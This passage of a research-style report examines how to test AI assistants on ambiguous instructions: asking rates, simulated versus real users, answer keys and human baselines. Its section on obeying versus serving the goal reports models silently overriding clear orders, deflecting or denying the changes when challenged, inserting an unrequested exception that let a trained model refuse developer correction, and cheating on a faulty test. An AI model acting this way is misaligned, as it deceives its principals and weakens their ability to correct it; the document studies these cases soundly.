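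The researchers also let three models decide when to ask, in 100 office-work sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The first question came on average 43% of the way through for GPT-5.2 and halfway through for Sonnet. That is late to ask about a missing goal, judging by the MCP-Atlas results. But supplying the goal early had made no reliable difference on the office tasks, so it is unclear whether waiting hurt the models' performance.

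These ask rates are also far lower than the 87%, 79% and 32% that Pu and colleagues recorded for the same models on tasks from the same office test. The models rank in the same order, but Sonnet 4.5 asked in most of Pu and colleagues' runs and in fewer than a quarter of these. A model's ask rate depends heavily on the set-up, and the two teams used different selections of tasks and perhaps different instructions and software.

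*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tested how much a model's tendency to ask depends on the *harness*, the software that gives the model its context and carries out its actions. The study combined five models with four harnesses. Each of 48 tasks had a complete version and six others in which the goal, the context or a constraint was either ambiguous or missing. Three runs of every combination made 20,160 in total. On these six versions, models asked in 27% of runs with one harness, NullClaw, and in 9% to 11% with the other three. The average rate varied about half as much between the five models.

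AM-Bench scores task completion and respect for constraints separately, and a run succeeds only if the agent achieves both. The average success rate was 76.5% on complete tasks, 25.0% with an ambiguous goal, and 12.5% with a missing goal, with the drop mostly due to agents not finishing. With a missing constraint, agents finished as often as before, 77.5% of the time, but no run succeeded. That zero needs careful interpretation because in one scheduling task, for example, the altered request omits the ban on access to protected material, but the scoring program still enforces it. A careful person might have asked permission first, but this test, like the others described here, has no human baseline.

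Nobody answers the agents' questions in AM-Bench, so an agent that stops and waits for a reply fails the task, even if waiting was the right decision. To estimate how much answers would have helped, the researchers replaced the result of every run that contained a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete task. The success rate on tasks with a missing goal then rises from 12.5% to 36.6%. On tasks with a missing constraint, it rises only from zero to 3.2%, because agents seldom asked about constraints. The method treats every question as if it had produced the complete instruction, so a vague or misdirected question counts as much as a precise one. It can therefore estimate how much asking could help, but not how well the agents asked.

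### Who answers the questions

In Ambig-SWE and LHAW, a simulated user answers the agent's questions using the complete task and a policy for replying. In Ambig-SWE, the user may use only what it has been given, and otherwise says that it doesn't have the information. In LHAW, it answers only questions about the deleted pieces and tells the agent to use its best judgement on everything else. The simulated user replies immediately and truthfully, and is the same for every agent. These properties are good for an experiment, and they come close to meeting the rule for asking's assumption that a question is fully informative.

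Real users are less helpful to an AI agent than simulated ones. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people take the simulated user's place in τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles airline and retail customers. The agent (GPT-5.2) and the 165 tasks stayed the same. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones.

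The simulators made the agent's job easier by volunteering information. A typical simulated customer opens with a full name, email address, order number and date, while a real one asks for help with a return "under Sarah". People also wrote curt messages and complained when the agent got something wrong. About 29% of their turns were short, compared with 1% for GPT-4o, and 15% were polite, compared with 49%. On a 100-point index of resemblance to real users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. More capable models did not reliably imitate people better. In a small trial, telling simulators to behave more like real customers made some habits more lifelike but lowered the overall index.

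When a simulated user volunteers details such as the order number, the test doesn't measure whether the assistant knows to ask for them, so it tends to overstate how well the assistant does. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports the same pattern for simulators trained on real conversations, with the assistant's apparent performance dropping as the simulated user becomes more realistic.

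*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that the error from simulating users varies, so experimenters cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. Changing only the model that played the customer moved the same agent's success rate on retail tasks from 67% to 76%. With American participants, the agent did worse than the simulation predicted on moderately difficult tasks (39% against 60%) and better on the hardest ones (31% against zero). Some narrowing of the gap between these two sets of tasks is expected, because the researchers had sorted the tasks by their simulated scores, and extreme scores tend to move towards the middle when measured again. The differences between groups of people are harder to explain this way. The agent succeeded 51% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39% with speakers of African American Vernacular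 English, and the simulation was also less accurate for the latter.

The human figures also have limits, because the participants in both studies were playing customers from a written brief. They knew exactly what they were supposed to want, whereas an executive may have only a half-formed plan.

### Principals who misspeak or change their minds

A question is less useful if the principal may answer wrongly or the assistant may misread the answer. Let *r* be the probability that the assistant has the right reading after the reply. The assistant should now ask when (r − p)L > c. With p = 0.8, L = 60 and c = 5 as before, a question that raises *r* to 0.9 saves 6 minutes on average, which is just enough to justify asking. A question that raises *r* only to 0.85 saves 3 minutes, which is less than c, so the assistant shouldn't ask it.

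Zhang and colleagues built a test called Drift-Bench++, in which a simulated user has limited patience and may change their mind without saying so. They reduced each shopping or customer-service task to a list of conditions, then introduced one of 11 kinds of fault into the request, such as omitting a condition or stating a false premise. Two language models had to agree on what had changed, and the researchers then ran the original and altered versions to confirm that the change affected the outcome as intended. The user has a fixed number of chances to change their mind, so agents that ask more questions don't face more changes.

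Asking helped even with this less reliable user. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an agent that never asked succeeded on 50% of retail service tasks, while one with a simple asking method succeeded on 68%. On airline tasks, the success rates were 47% and 55%. In online shopping, where a wrong guess did less damage, the simple method raised success only from 52.5% to 54.8%, and one published method for tracking the user's wishes did worse than never asking, at 45.6%.

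The shopping results also show how well expected information gain works for choosing questions. BED-LLM, a method based on this idea, uncovered 48% of users' hidden wishes, compared with 34% for simple asking, but its success rate was only slightly higher (56.0% against 54.8%). Zhang and colleagues separate successes where the agent had uncovered all the hidden wishes from those where it had not. BED-LLM had about 7 points more of the first kind and 5 points fewer of the second. It might therefore have correctly guessed much of what it learned by asking. *CLEAT*'s measure accounts for this possibility by comparing a question with what the agent would have done alone.

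People also change their minds, which makes it harder to decide when to ask. The May study supports settling the goal within the first few actions, but in a long task that early answer may be out of date by the end. An assistant that confirms the plan on Monday may need to check again before it writes to the board.

### Why more questions is not a better score

How often an assistant asks is a poor score on its own. Most models ask too little, but Llama 3.1 asked about nearly everything, whether or not anything was missing. The number of questions is a poor score too. In Ambig-SWE, Qwen 3 Coder asked six questions per task when required to ask and Claude Sonnet 4 asked four, but they fixed similar shares of the faults. Sonnet examined the code first and then asked about what it couldn't find there.

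Extra questions also tend to help less. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one condition that the user was a busy executive, and in another that the user was sitting beside it waiting to help. It asked the executive 124 questions, and its average score for partial progress rose by 16.7 points. It asked the user beside it 266 questions, and the score rose by 25.6 points. The additional 142 questions added 8.9 points, less than half as much per question as the questions to the executive.

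Gain per question has the opposite fault, because it rewards an assistant that asks only when the benefit is obvious. Suppose two assistants each handle 100 tasks. One asks 20 questions and prevents 10 mistakes, and the other asks 60 and prevents 20. The first prevents more mistakes per question. But if a mistake wastes an hour of the principal's time and a question takes five minutes, the first saves 500 minutes and the second 900. If a question takes 20 minutes, the first still saves 200 and the second saves nothing. We therefore can't tell which assistant is better from the number of questions or the ratio unless we also know how much of the principal's time questions and mistakes take.

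The mix of clear and unclear tasks matters just as much. Zhang and colleagues examined 16,596 sessions from a working agent service and found that the request didn't match the user's intention in about 24% of the sessions on which their judges agreed. If 24 requests in 100 need a question and each question takes five minutes, an assistant that always asks uses 500 minutes of its principal's time, and one that asks only when necessary uses 120. With IN3's mix, where 88 requests in 100 are vague, the figures are 500 and 440. A test made up mostly of unclear requests can hardly distinguish an assistant that knows when to ask from one that always asks.

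## Who decides which interpretation was correct

Suppose the assistant moves the supplier review to Friday, keeps the one-to-one and the board call, and tells the executive what it has done. Whether it read her message correctly depends on who writes the answer key. The test's designer can declare what the executive meant, or the executive can say so herself, either before the assistant starts or after she sees the result. Outsiders can also read the message, and the key can then hold either the reading most of them chose or every reading, with the share of people who chose it. These five keys usually agree on easy instructions, but on hard ones they can differ enough to change which of two delegates scores higher.

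### When the test's designer decides

Most tests of unclear instructions use answers that their designers fixed in advance. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) is a test for kitchen robots built from 1,000 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the clear version asks the robot to make coffee and pour it into a ceramic mug, while the ambiguous version asks for "a mug" in a kitchen that has both a ceramic mug and a glass one. Each pair includes a recorded user intent, a clarifying question and its answer.

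The best argument for this kind of answer key is that it leaves no doubt about what the user wanted, because the researchers started from a clear task and had ChatGPT write an ambiguous version of it. They can also produce thousands of these items, give every delegate the same ones, and compare how each delegate handles the clear and ambiguous versions of the same task.

When a test's designer decides which interpretation was correct, the typical error is to treat the designer's assumptions as facts about users. AmbiK sorts its ambiguous tasks by the knowledge needed to resolve them: human preferences (42% of pairs), common sense (42.5%) and safety (15.5%). By its standard, a good robot asks about every preference but limits its questions about the other two. For example, it should not ask whether to wash the vegetables for a salad, because a user who wants them unwashed is responsible for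 saying so. That seems reasonable, but AmbiK counts which mug to use for coffee as a preference, so a robot that simply picks one has made a mistake, even though plenty of people would rather not be asked.

Three members of the research team annotated the data and agreed more than 95% of the time. They worked from shared guidelines, so their agreement is weak evidence that other people would agree with them. The team ignored earlier conversation to keep the comparison between methods fair. "Put the cup on the kitchen table" therefore counts as ambiguous in a kitchen with several cups, even right after "Bring me the ceramic cup". A person who remembered the first request would find the second one clear, but would lose marks for acting on it.

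### Asking the principal before the work starts

The obvious alternative is to ask the principal, since the instruction expresses her wishes and she knows things about them that nobody else does. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) reports that people predict their own film ratings better than recommender systems do. The paper contrasts two explanations. People's predictions may mostly repeat what their past ratings, and those of similar people, already reveal, or people may know something about how well a particular film suits them that isn't recorded in any rating. Similarly, the executive may know that Leo appears only in the first ten minutes, which makes a late arrival useless, and her calendar wouldn't show this.

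If the person giving the instruction writes down what she wants and the experimenter seals that answer before the assistant begins, the assistant's choice and explanation cannot influence the answer key. An advance statement is therefore the best key for testing whether an AI picks the intended reading more often than a human assistant given the same text.

The weakness of an advance statement is that the principal may not yet have a preference to state. The executive may not have thought about the one-to-one when she typed her message. If the experimenter then asks whether she wanted it moved, she will probably say yes or no, and the answer key will contain a preference that the question created. The experimenter can reduce this problem by also offering "either is fine" and "I hadn't decided" as answers, and by accepting any sensible plan when she picks one of them.

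The person who gives an instruction can't anticipate everything. She may write "move the supplier review to Friday" without knowing that the supplier can only manage seven in the morning. People also make mistakes about themselves. In the film study, the person's statement is a forecast, and the rating they eventually give is the truth. Their forecast can be wrong even when it is more accurate than the machine's.

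### Asking the principal afterwards

A principal who waits until the work is done can judge the actual result instead of an imagined one. Many people can't describe the letter they want but recognise it when they see it. Endorsement is also the only key that can directly test the third of the four claims, that principals endorse the AI's work more often.

Approval or rejection alone doesn't show why the principal was dissatisfied. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed format for recording work that people and AI agents share, also has the reviewer note whether a correction preserved the draft's intent. In its example, an agent drafts an explanation of an insurance decision, and the reviewer adds a missing policy detail but keeps the decision, so the reviewer records that the intent was preserved. A reviewer who reversed the decision would record that it was not.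 A test could use this distinction to tell whether a delegate misunderstood the principal or understood but wrote badly. However, an insurer's reviewer is not always the person who gave the instruction, so the approval may come from someone who doesn't know what that person meant.

The main danger of judging afterwards is hindsight. Suppose the assistant keeps the board call, the call overruns by forty minutes, and the executive misses Leo's scene. She may now think the assistant should obviously have cancelled the call, although on Monday she would have insisted on attending. If the call had ended early, she would have praised the same decision.

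An experiment with AI models suggests how much easier it is to identify intentions once the outcome is known. *EgoIntent* (Pan, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested models on short first-person videos of everyday work such as cooking and repairs. Each clip stops just before its result becomes visible, and the model must state what the person is trying to do, why, and what they will do next. When the researchers also showed four models the result, the average score for the immediate goal rose from 49.8 to 57.6 out of 100. Showing the start of the next step raised the score for the next action from 39.3 to 52.5. A principal who judges the work after seeing the outcome has a similar advantage over the delegate who had to decide beforehand. The legal standard for interpreting a principal's words avoids this problem because it is based on what was reasonable given what the delegate knew at the time.

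The work can also change what the principal wants. A confident covering note may persuade the executive that Friday was her idea. Unlike in an advance statement, her wish is now fully formed, but the assistant helped form it. Her approval then shows that she likes the result, but it is weak evidence that the assistant worked out what she had meant.

An experimenter who asks a principal what she meant both before and after she sees the work can measure how much her answers differ. Suppose the executive contradicts her earlier answer on 10 of 100 instructions, each with only two possible readings. A delegate that inferred her original wishes perfectly would score 90 against her later answers. A rival that scored 93 might understand her no better and have been luckier or more persuasive.

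### How a majority key can reverse a ranking

When the principal is unavailable, researchers often show the instruction to several annotators and adopt the reading that most of them choose. Besides being convenient, this method resembles the law's "reasonable reader" standard and limits the effect of one annotator's carelessness. It also protects the delegate from a principal who claims to have meant something no reader could have guessed. If the executive wrote "Thursday" and meant Wednesday, it would be unfair to blame an assistant who had no way of knowing.

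The most common reading of an instruction is not always the one the principal intended. Suppose 100 instructions have two possible readings each, and most annotators pick the intended reading on 70 of them. An AI system that always picks the majority's reading would score 100 against an answer key based on the majority's choices, but 70 against one based on the principal's intent.

A second delegate knows the principal well and picks her intended reading 85% of the time. Suppose its errors are independent of the majority's, meaning that it is no more likely to go wrong where they do than elsewhere. With only two readings, it matches the majority when both are right and also when both are wrong:

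0.85 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.595 + 0.045 = 0.64

| Delegate | Score on the principal's key | Score on the majority key |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the majority | 70 | 100 |
| Right 85% of the time | 85 | 64 |
| Always right | 100 | 70 |

The delegate that understands the principal better by 15 points scores 36 points lower on the majority key. Even a delegate that never misreads her gets only 70 on that key, and it could raise that score only by misreading her.

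The reversal doesn't depend on the errors being independent. If all 15 of the second delegate's errors fell among the 30 instructions that the majority also misread, it would score 85 on the majority key, still well below the copier. If they all fell among the other 70, it would score 55. With three or more possible readings, the delegate's wrong answers might differ from the majority's, so it would also get fewer points by accident.

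The choice of who decides the correct interpretation matters when comparing AI with people because the two may be good at different things. A language model trained on the writing of millions of people may be very good at predicting the usual reading of a sentence, while a secretary with ten years' experience knows how one executive writes. An answer key based on the annotators' majority reading rewards knowledge of common usage and can penalize knowledge of the individual. It can also favour the humans if those in the baseline come from the same pool as the annotators and share their habits.

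It is therefore worth measuring how often the majority's interpretation matches the principal's before relying on it. If they match in 98 of 100 cases, the majority is a good substitute for her. If they match in only 70, an assistant could score high on the majority key and still have a mediocre understanding of what she meant.

### When several readings are legitimate

All the answer keys described so far give one right answer, but some instructions don't have a single right answer. Database questions are clear examples because each reading leads to a different result. Suppose someone asks a college database which courses every teacher offers. They could want each teacher's list of courses, or only the courses that all the teachers have in common. *AMBROSIA* (2024) collects ambiguous questions like this and pairs each with its possible interpretations and the database query that each interpretation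 requires. The leading models of the time struggled to produce correct queries for the different interpretations. A key with only one query per question would have hidden that weakness and caused some valid answers to be marked wrong.

Large groups of annotators also split on ordinary sentences. ChaosNLI (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) contains 100 judgements on each of 4,645 items. For most items, annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Models of that period scored almost perfectly on items where people agreed, and barely better than chance where they didn't. But when people split 55 to 45, an answer key based on the majority also marks 45 of every 100 people wrong. About two thirds of the items are in the dataset because only three of five earlier annotators had agreed on them, so it overstates how often people disagree in general.

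Annotators may split on a label because they read the sentence differently, because they read it alike but disagree about what follows from it, or because some were careless. AmbiEnt, from Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), isolates the first cause by having linguists write out the separate readings of 1,645 examples and label each reading. For instance, "Anna and John are married" may or may not mean that they are married to each other. Outside judges accepted 90% of the readings in the dataset but only 32% of those that GPT-4 produced. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the approach is still useful because it links every accepted answer to a stated reading.

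People can reasonably disagree about plans even more than about sentences. Pan and colleagues asked three people to complete the EgoIntent task on 320 steps from the videos. When the question was what the person in the video would do next, they found more than one reasonable answer in 32.8% of cases and judged that another 29.1% could not be predicted reliably. The remaining cases, about 38%, had a single predictable answer.

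EgoIntent's answer key for the next action records what the person in the video did next. The three people tested averaged 60.8 out of 100 on predicting that action and 78.3 on identifying the immediate goal. The best model on the same steps, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Turbo, scored 45.5 and 59.7. People were clearly ahead, but they too lost many points on the next action, and some of those losses must reflect reasonable predictions that did not come true.

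The researchers also had a second AI judge score whether each predicted action was feasible, without showing it what had really happened. Over the full set of 3,014 steps, one open model, Qwen3-VL-32B, scored 30.4 against the recorded next action and 72.7 for feasibility. The gap suggests that accepting only one answer means marking a good many acceptable ones wrong. It can't be used to count them, because the two scores come from different judges and an action can be feasible without being sensible, such as washing a spoon at an arbitrary point while cooking.

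### Scoring against a set or a spread of readings

The simplest remedy is a key that lists every acceptable reading. A delegate that has to act is right if its action fits any reading on the list. A delegate that only has to describe the possibilities should be scored on *recall*, the share of acceptable readings it found, and *precision*, the share of the readings it offered that are acceptable.

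Suppose the executive's message has two acceptable readings. An assistant that offers only one of them has 100% precision and 50% recall. An assistant that offers ten readings, including both acceptable ones, has 20% precision and 100% recall. Scoring on recall alone would reward assistants for listing every reading imaginable. Researchers often combine the two figures into their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. This gives 0.67 to the first assistant and 0.33 to the second.

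A list gives the same credit to a reading that 70 of 100 annotators chose and one that 30 chose. A key based on the full spread of answers keeps those proportions. It could, for example, give the delegate credit equal to the share of annotators who agree with it, 0.7 for the first reading and 0.3 for the second. But a delegate maximises that score by always choosing the most popular reading, so this scoring rewards the same behaviour as a majority key.

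A better method is to have the delegate state a probability for each reading and to measure how far these are from the annotators' shares. One measure adds up the squared differences:

error = Σ(qᵢ − sᵢ)²

where qᵢ is the delegate's probability for reading i and sᵢ is the share of annotators who chose it. With a 70–30 split, a delegate that is certain of the majority reading has an error of 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. One that considers the readings equally likely has an error of 0.08, and one that says 70–30 has none. The delegate that recognises the doubt now beats the one that picks the winner with too much confidence. Nie and colleagues compared models with people on ChaosNLI in much the same way, using measures based on entropy.

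An answer key that records the full spread of annotators' readings keeps information that a majority-only key loses, since a researcher can work out the majority from the spread but not the reverse. However, it also counts mistakes as readings. If five annotators in 100 misread "Thursday" as "Tuesday", the ideal delegate under this key assigns Tuesday a probability of 5%. Requiring annotators to explain their reading, as the linguists did for AmbiEnt, would remove most such cases.

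The spread also doesn't settle whether the delegate should ask or guess. That depends partly on the probability that the writer meant a given reading, which may differ from the share of readers who chose it. If a wrong guess wastes an hour of the executive's time and a question takes five minutes, a guess with a 70% chance of being right has an expected loss of 18 minutes, so asking is better. But a 70–30 split among readers doesn't establish that chance. Ninety readers in 100 may take "afternoon" to start at noon when this executive always means three o'clock. To find out whether the spread is a good guide, researchers would have to collect principals' own statements of what they meant for many instructions and check whether readings with 70% support are the intended ones about 70% of the time.

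### Obeying the words or serving the goal

A delegate can understand an instruction perfectly and still do something else, because it thinks that would serve the principal better or because it objects to the request. Whether this counts as an error depends on the criteria in the answer key.

AlShikh (2026), in *I Know Better Than You*, judges a model's response by the wording of the instruction. The study gave 15 models 145 lawful, clear work instructions from 12 areas of business. The tasks included drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated, writing a personnel policy and updating software. By the study's standard, a model should write what the user requested or keep any suggested changes clearly separate from the main draft. A draft that weakens or alters the instruction without telling the user is called a silent override.

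Claude Opus 5.5 silently overrode 62 of the 145 orders (42.8%), and Claude Fable 5.2 overrode 43 (29.7%). The other 13 models together did so in 109 of 1,885 cases (5.8%). Among those 13, Gemini 4 Neon reached 13.8% and GPT-6.2 Sol 12.4%, while the remaining 11 averaged about 4.5%. Opus 5.5 therefore overrode orders about three times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, the nearest model from another company, and roughly ten times as often as the average of the remaining 11. The gap between the Claude models and the others was widest in human resources work, where the two Claude models averaged 66.7% and the others 5.1%.

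Each model attempted each order once, and some attempts gave no usable result. Leaving those out raises the two Claude figures to 46.3% and 35.8%. With 145 orders, the margin of error for Opus 5.5 is about eight percentage points either way, so chance doesn't explain the difference between it and the other models.

A more serious doubt is who decided that a draft was an override. AlShikh's abstract doesn't identify the person or language model that made this judgment, or report how often two judges agreed. A payment clause that adds "unless otherwise required by law", for example, may weaken the instruction, or it may only state what would be true anyway. A judge who counts every such addition will find many more overrides than one who counts only changes to the terms, and will find most of them in the models that write the most cautiously.

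The author also has a commercial interest in the result. MIT Technology Review's *Waseem AlShikh*, a speaker biography, lists AlShikh as chief technology officer and co-founder of Writer, which sells AI to large businesses. Writer has its own language models, so it competes with the companies whose models did worst. This is a good reason to want an independent team to judge the same drafts without knowing which model wrote them, though it doesn't make the figures wrong.

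AlShikh also challenged Claude about 65 of the overrides, over four turns of conversation. Claude explicitly admitted substituting its own judgement in 49 cases, and in 13 it deflected, denied the change or kept its caveats. Breunig (2026) argues in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* that a model's apology is not evidence of anything, and that unwanted initiative can look like sabotage. A model under pressure may agree even with a false accusation, so its admission can't reliably establish why it changed the text, though comparing the draft with the order can establish that it did.

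Breunig was writing about a separate controversy in November, when users accused Claude of deliberately sabotaging their machine-learning projects. MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026) reports that Anthropic denied training Claude to sabotage work. The denial came before AlShikh's study and doesn't address business documents.

One user's experience shows how an assistant can do harm by changing a request without saying so. *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform* (2026) describes an experiment on training a model to accept correction by its developers. Lundqvist asked Claude Opus 5.5 to help write training documents that would make this attitude believable "even in extreme cases". Claude added an unrequested exception that lets a model decline to carry out a change it finds abhorrent. The trained model then never consented to objectionable retraining,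 although the same technique had worked for other beliefs. Lundqvist calls this evidence highly anecdotal. But anyone who hadn't spotted the exception would have concluded that the technique had failed, even though it had not been fairly tested.

One reason to follow an instruction literally is that the delegate may not know why it was given. An executive who asks for 90-day payment terms may have conceded something else to get them, so an assistant who changes the figure to the usual 60 days is acting on less information than the executive had. The executive is also responsible for the contract, and she can't correct a change she hasn't seen. Even if most of the changes are improvements, she now has to check every draft against her instructions, which takes up much of the time that delegating was supposed to save.

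Those who would serve the goal can reply that nobody wants strict obedience either, since an assistant who empties the executive's calendar and tells nobody has followed her words. The law lets a delegate do what is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, and good assistants do so routinely. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, Willison (2026) describes asking Claude Fable 5 to look at a program's dependencies, the outside code it relies on, to help explain an unwanted scrollbar. Claude then opened web browsers on Willison's computer and inspected the page without being told to. Willison watched "in fascination". The extra steps plainly served the stated purpose of finding the cause, though they might have alarmed someone else.

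Models can also be too ready to comply. In *A Cross-Model Study of Over-Compliance in Large Language Models*, Gupta gave four models 400 prompts that were incomplete, ambiguous, contradictory or nonsensical. The contradictory prompts were impossible to obey in full. The models gave a substantive answer in 58.0% to 98.8% of cases, when they should have asked for clarification, refused or held back. The exact rates depend on the fixed rules used to classify the responses, and newer models have replaced at least some of the four.

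The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they are mostly discussing different instructions. When an instruction leaves something open, the delegate has to use the goal to fill the gap. AlShikh's orders were supposed to be clear, so the goal could only be a reason to depart from them. Even then, it matters whose goal it is. A model might add a notice period to a dismissal letter because it infers that the employer wants a letter that will stand up in court, or it might do so to protect the employee. The first reason is an inference about the employer's intent, which may be mistaken. The second is a judgement about what the employer ought to do, which may be defensible on other grounds but is no evidence of how well the model understood her. Because AlShikh's override rates combine the two, we can't use them to tell how often models misread their instructions, only how often they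 departed from them.

So the same draft can fail one test and pass another. XYBench, for example, rewards serving the underlying goal. A company reporting a high score on such a test and a critic citing AlShikh may be describing the same behavior.

### Flagging a change

Most of this dispute is about delegates that don't tell the principal about their objections. AlShikh's standard allows a delegate to write what the principal asked for and put its objection in a separate note. Suppose an executive asks for a letter confirming 90-day payment terms, and the assistant finds a signed contract that specifies 60. The assistant should write 90 days in the letter and add a note above it: "The contract on file says 60. Has this changed?"

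If she negotiated new terms by telephone yesterday, she ignores the note and sends the letter, and if she misremembered, she corrects the figure. Suppose there is an 80% chance that she means 90, and that a wrong letter wastes an hour of her time. Silently obeying then wastes 12 minutes on average, and silently changing the figure wastes 48. A note takes her perhaps half a minute to read. It also takes less time than asking before starting, because the assistant doesn't have to wait for a reply.

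This works only if she sees the note before the letter goes out, because afterward she can no longer make the decision. Notes are also less useful when there are too many. An executive who gets twenty caveats a day will stop reading them and miss the one about the contract.

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), which examines models that depart from a requested task, found cases ranging from fully disclosed to invisible to the user. In one, a model asked to summarise a document reasoned at length that the document was fabricated propaganda, then produced a summary that was unfaithful to the task. A user who read only the summary would not have learned that the model considered the document fabricated.

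An assistant can report a problem and still do the work well. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested 44 versions of AI models on a coding task designed so that a faulty software test contradicted the written instructions. The versions that cheated less were more likely to tell the user about the contradiction, and almost all of them still wrote correct code. Claude Opus 5 reported the contradiction every time. But by the paper's estimate, about half of the agents that cheated also mentioned the faulty test, so reporting a problem doesn't guarantee that an assistant followed the instructions.

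A test should therefore give separate scores for whether the main piece of work follows the instruction and whether the delegate reported any conflict or change. The letter that gives 90 days and includes a note about the contract passes on both. The letter that gives 90 days without a note passes only on the first, and one that gives 60 days without a note fails both. A letter that gives 60 days and includes an explanation passes only on the second, and people who disagree about obedience can then decide how much that is worth.

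## Who counts as a competent human delegate

Whether an AI beats a competent human assistant depends on which human takes the same test. Suppose the AI correctly interprets 80% of the executive's messages. It would do better than a stranger recruited online who scored 60% or a trained assistant in her first week who scored 75%, but worse than an assistant who had worked for the executive for ten years and scored 90%.

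### Three human baselines

Strangers recruited online are cheap and quick to find, but they may never have managed anyone's calendar, and they have little reason to care whether the executive sees Leo's play. If a model beats them, it reads the messages better than members of the public do for the fee they were paid. That result is useful to someone choosing between an AI and a person hired for an hour, but it is weak evidence about how the model compares with competent assistants unless the experimenter has checked that the strangers are competent.

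A trained assistant who is new to the executive is the natural baseline for the claim that an AI picks the intended reading more often from the same text. She knows that a board call is harder to move than a one-to-one and that a supplier needs prompt notice, but, like a model that has just received the message, she doesn't know the executive's habits. A model that beats her is therefore better at combining general knowledge with the material supplied. She is also the closest match to the law's reasonable person in the same position.

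An assistant who has worked for the executive for ten years sets a higher bar but makes the result harder to interpret. If the model could search ten years of the executive's mail while the assistant relied on memory, a win for the model might reflect better records more than better understanding. A win would be remarkable if the model had only the message and the calendar, but a loss would not show that it reads badly, because the assistant may know that Leo appears only in the first ten minutes, which nobody could infer from the message.

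Tests with simulated principals rarely allow this last comparison, because human assistants don't have years of experience working for a simulated user. Experimenters could still create some familiarity by having a person and a model each complete the first 15 of a *π-Bench* user's 20 tasks, then testing both on the last five.

### What familiarity is worth

The value of knowing the principal, or the principal's work, varies greatly between studies. The largest effect comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR. METR compared the maintainers of one of its own software projects with outside contractors on five real problems from that project. On the four problems with times for both groups, the maintainers took 5 minutes on three and 20 minutes on the other. The contractors took 69 to 113 minutes, roughly 5 to 18 times as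 long.

One of these problems resembles the executive's message. Its description was a single line: "Currently the hierarchical bootstrapping does not reweight runs." (Bootstrapping estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data.) A maintainer fixed it in 20 minutes, while a contractor spent 113 minutes on a solution that still needed changes before the project could use it.

These are only four comparisons, and they don't isolate familiarity. The contractors often didn't know the tools and asked questions such as "what is bootstrapping again?", so some of the delay came from missing expertise. The AI models of the time knew the tools but struggled with the wider context of the project. In about 30 attempts, they never completed the task of adding simple comments to ten files, which maintainers finished in under five minutes. Those models are long out of date, but the choice of baseline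 still matters. If an AI took 30 minutes to solve the problem that took a contractor 81, it would be nearly three times as fast as the contractor but still take six times as long as the maintainer.

Familiarity made much less difference when Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues (2010), in *The closeness-communication bias*, tested whether spouses understand each other's ambiguous remarks better than strangers do. They recruited 24 couples, married for 14.4 years on average, and seated two couples at a time in a circle, facing away from one another. The speaker read out ten phrases, trying to convey one of four listed meanings for each. "What have you been up to?", for example, could express irritation at a late arrival or suspicion of an affair. The three listeners, including the speaker's spouse, chose the meaning they thought the speaker intended.

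Everyone did better than the 2.5 out of 10 expected from guessing, but spouses were not significantly more accurate than strangers. In a similar experiment with 60 students in mixed-sex couples, partners did slightly better than strangers, though the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.09). With only 12 sessions of married couples, the first experiment could have missed a modest advantage. The spouses also had little chance to use what they knew about each other, because the experimenters assigned the meanings and removed the circumstances in which a spouse would normally say such things.

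The two results are compatible if familiarity helps mainly when the instruction concerns something the two people have shared. Savitsky and colleagues suggest that a chef and a sous-chef may communicate unusually well about the kitchen but go wrong when they assume that this carries over to everything else. An executive's long-serving assistant may therefore be excellent with calendar requests but ordinary when asked to choose a birthday present. Researchers who use her as "the familiar baseline" should specify which kinds of request she is familiar with.

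### Relatives who decide for patients

Medicine has the most evidence on how well people know what someone close to them wants. When patients can't make decisions, doctors usually ask a *surrogate*, often a relative, to choose what the patient would have chosen. Researchers test how well surrogates do this by asking patients what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations and separately asking the surrogates to predict the answers. The patient is the principal, the surrogate is the delegate, and the predictions are checked against the patient's own answers.

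*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a review by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, combined 16 such studies, covering 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than the next of kin the law would appoint. Discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy overall either, although some studies suggest otherwise. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, which reviews studies with scenarios in which an illness has impaired the patient's thinking, reports a median agreement of 71%. In one of its studies, with 50 pairs, prior discussion was associated with markedly higher accuracy. In another, surrogates did better after hearing the patient discuss their values.

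An accuracy of 68% may sound like partial knowledge of the individual, but much of it could come from knowing what people in general want. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, tested this with a rule that ignores the individual entirely. It predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise don't. The researchers applied it to the scenarios from the earlier studies that gave enough information. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and the surrogates in the same scenarios in 78.4%. (Both figures are above 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier.)

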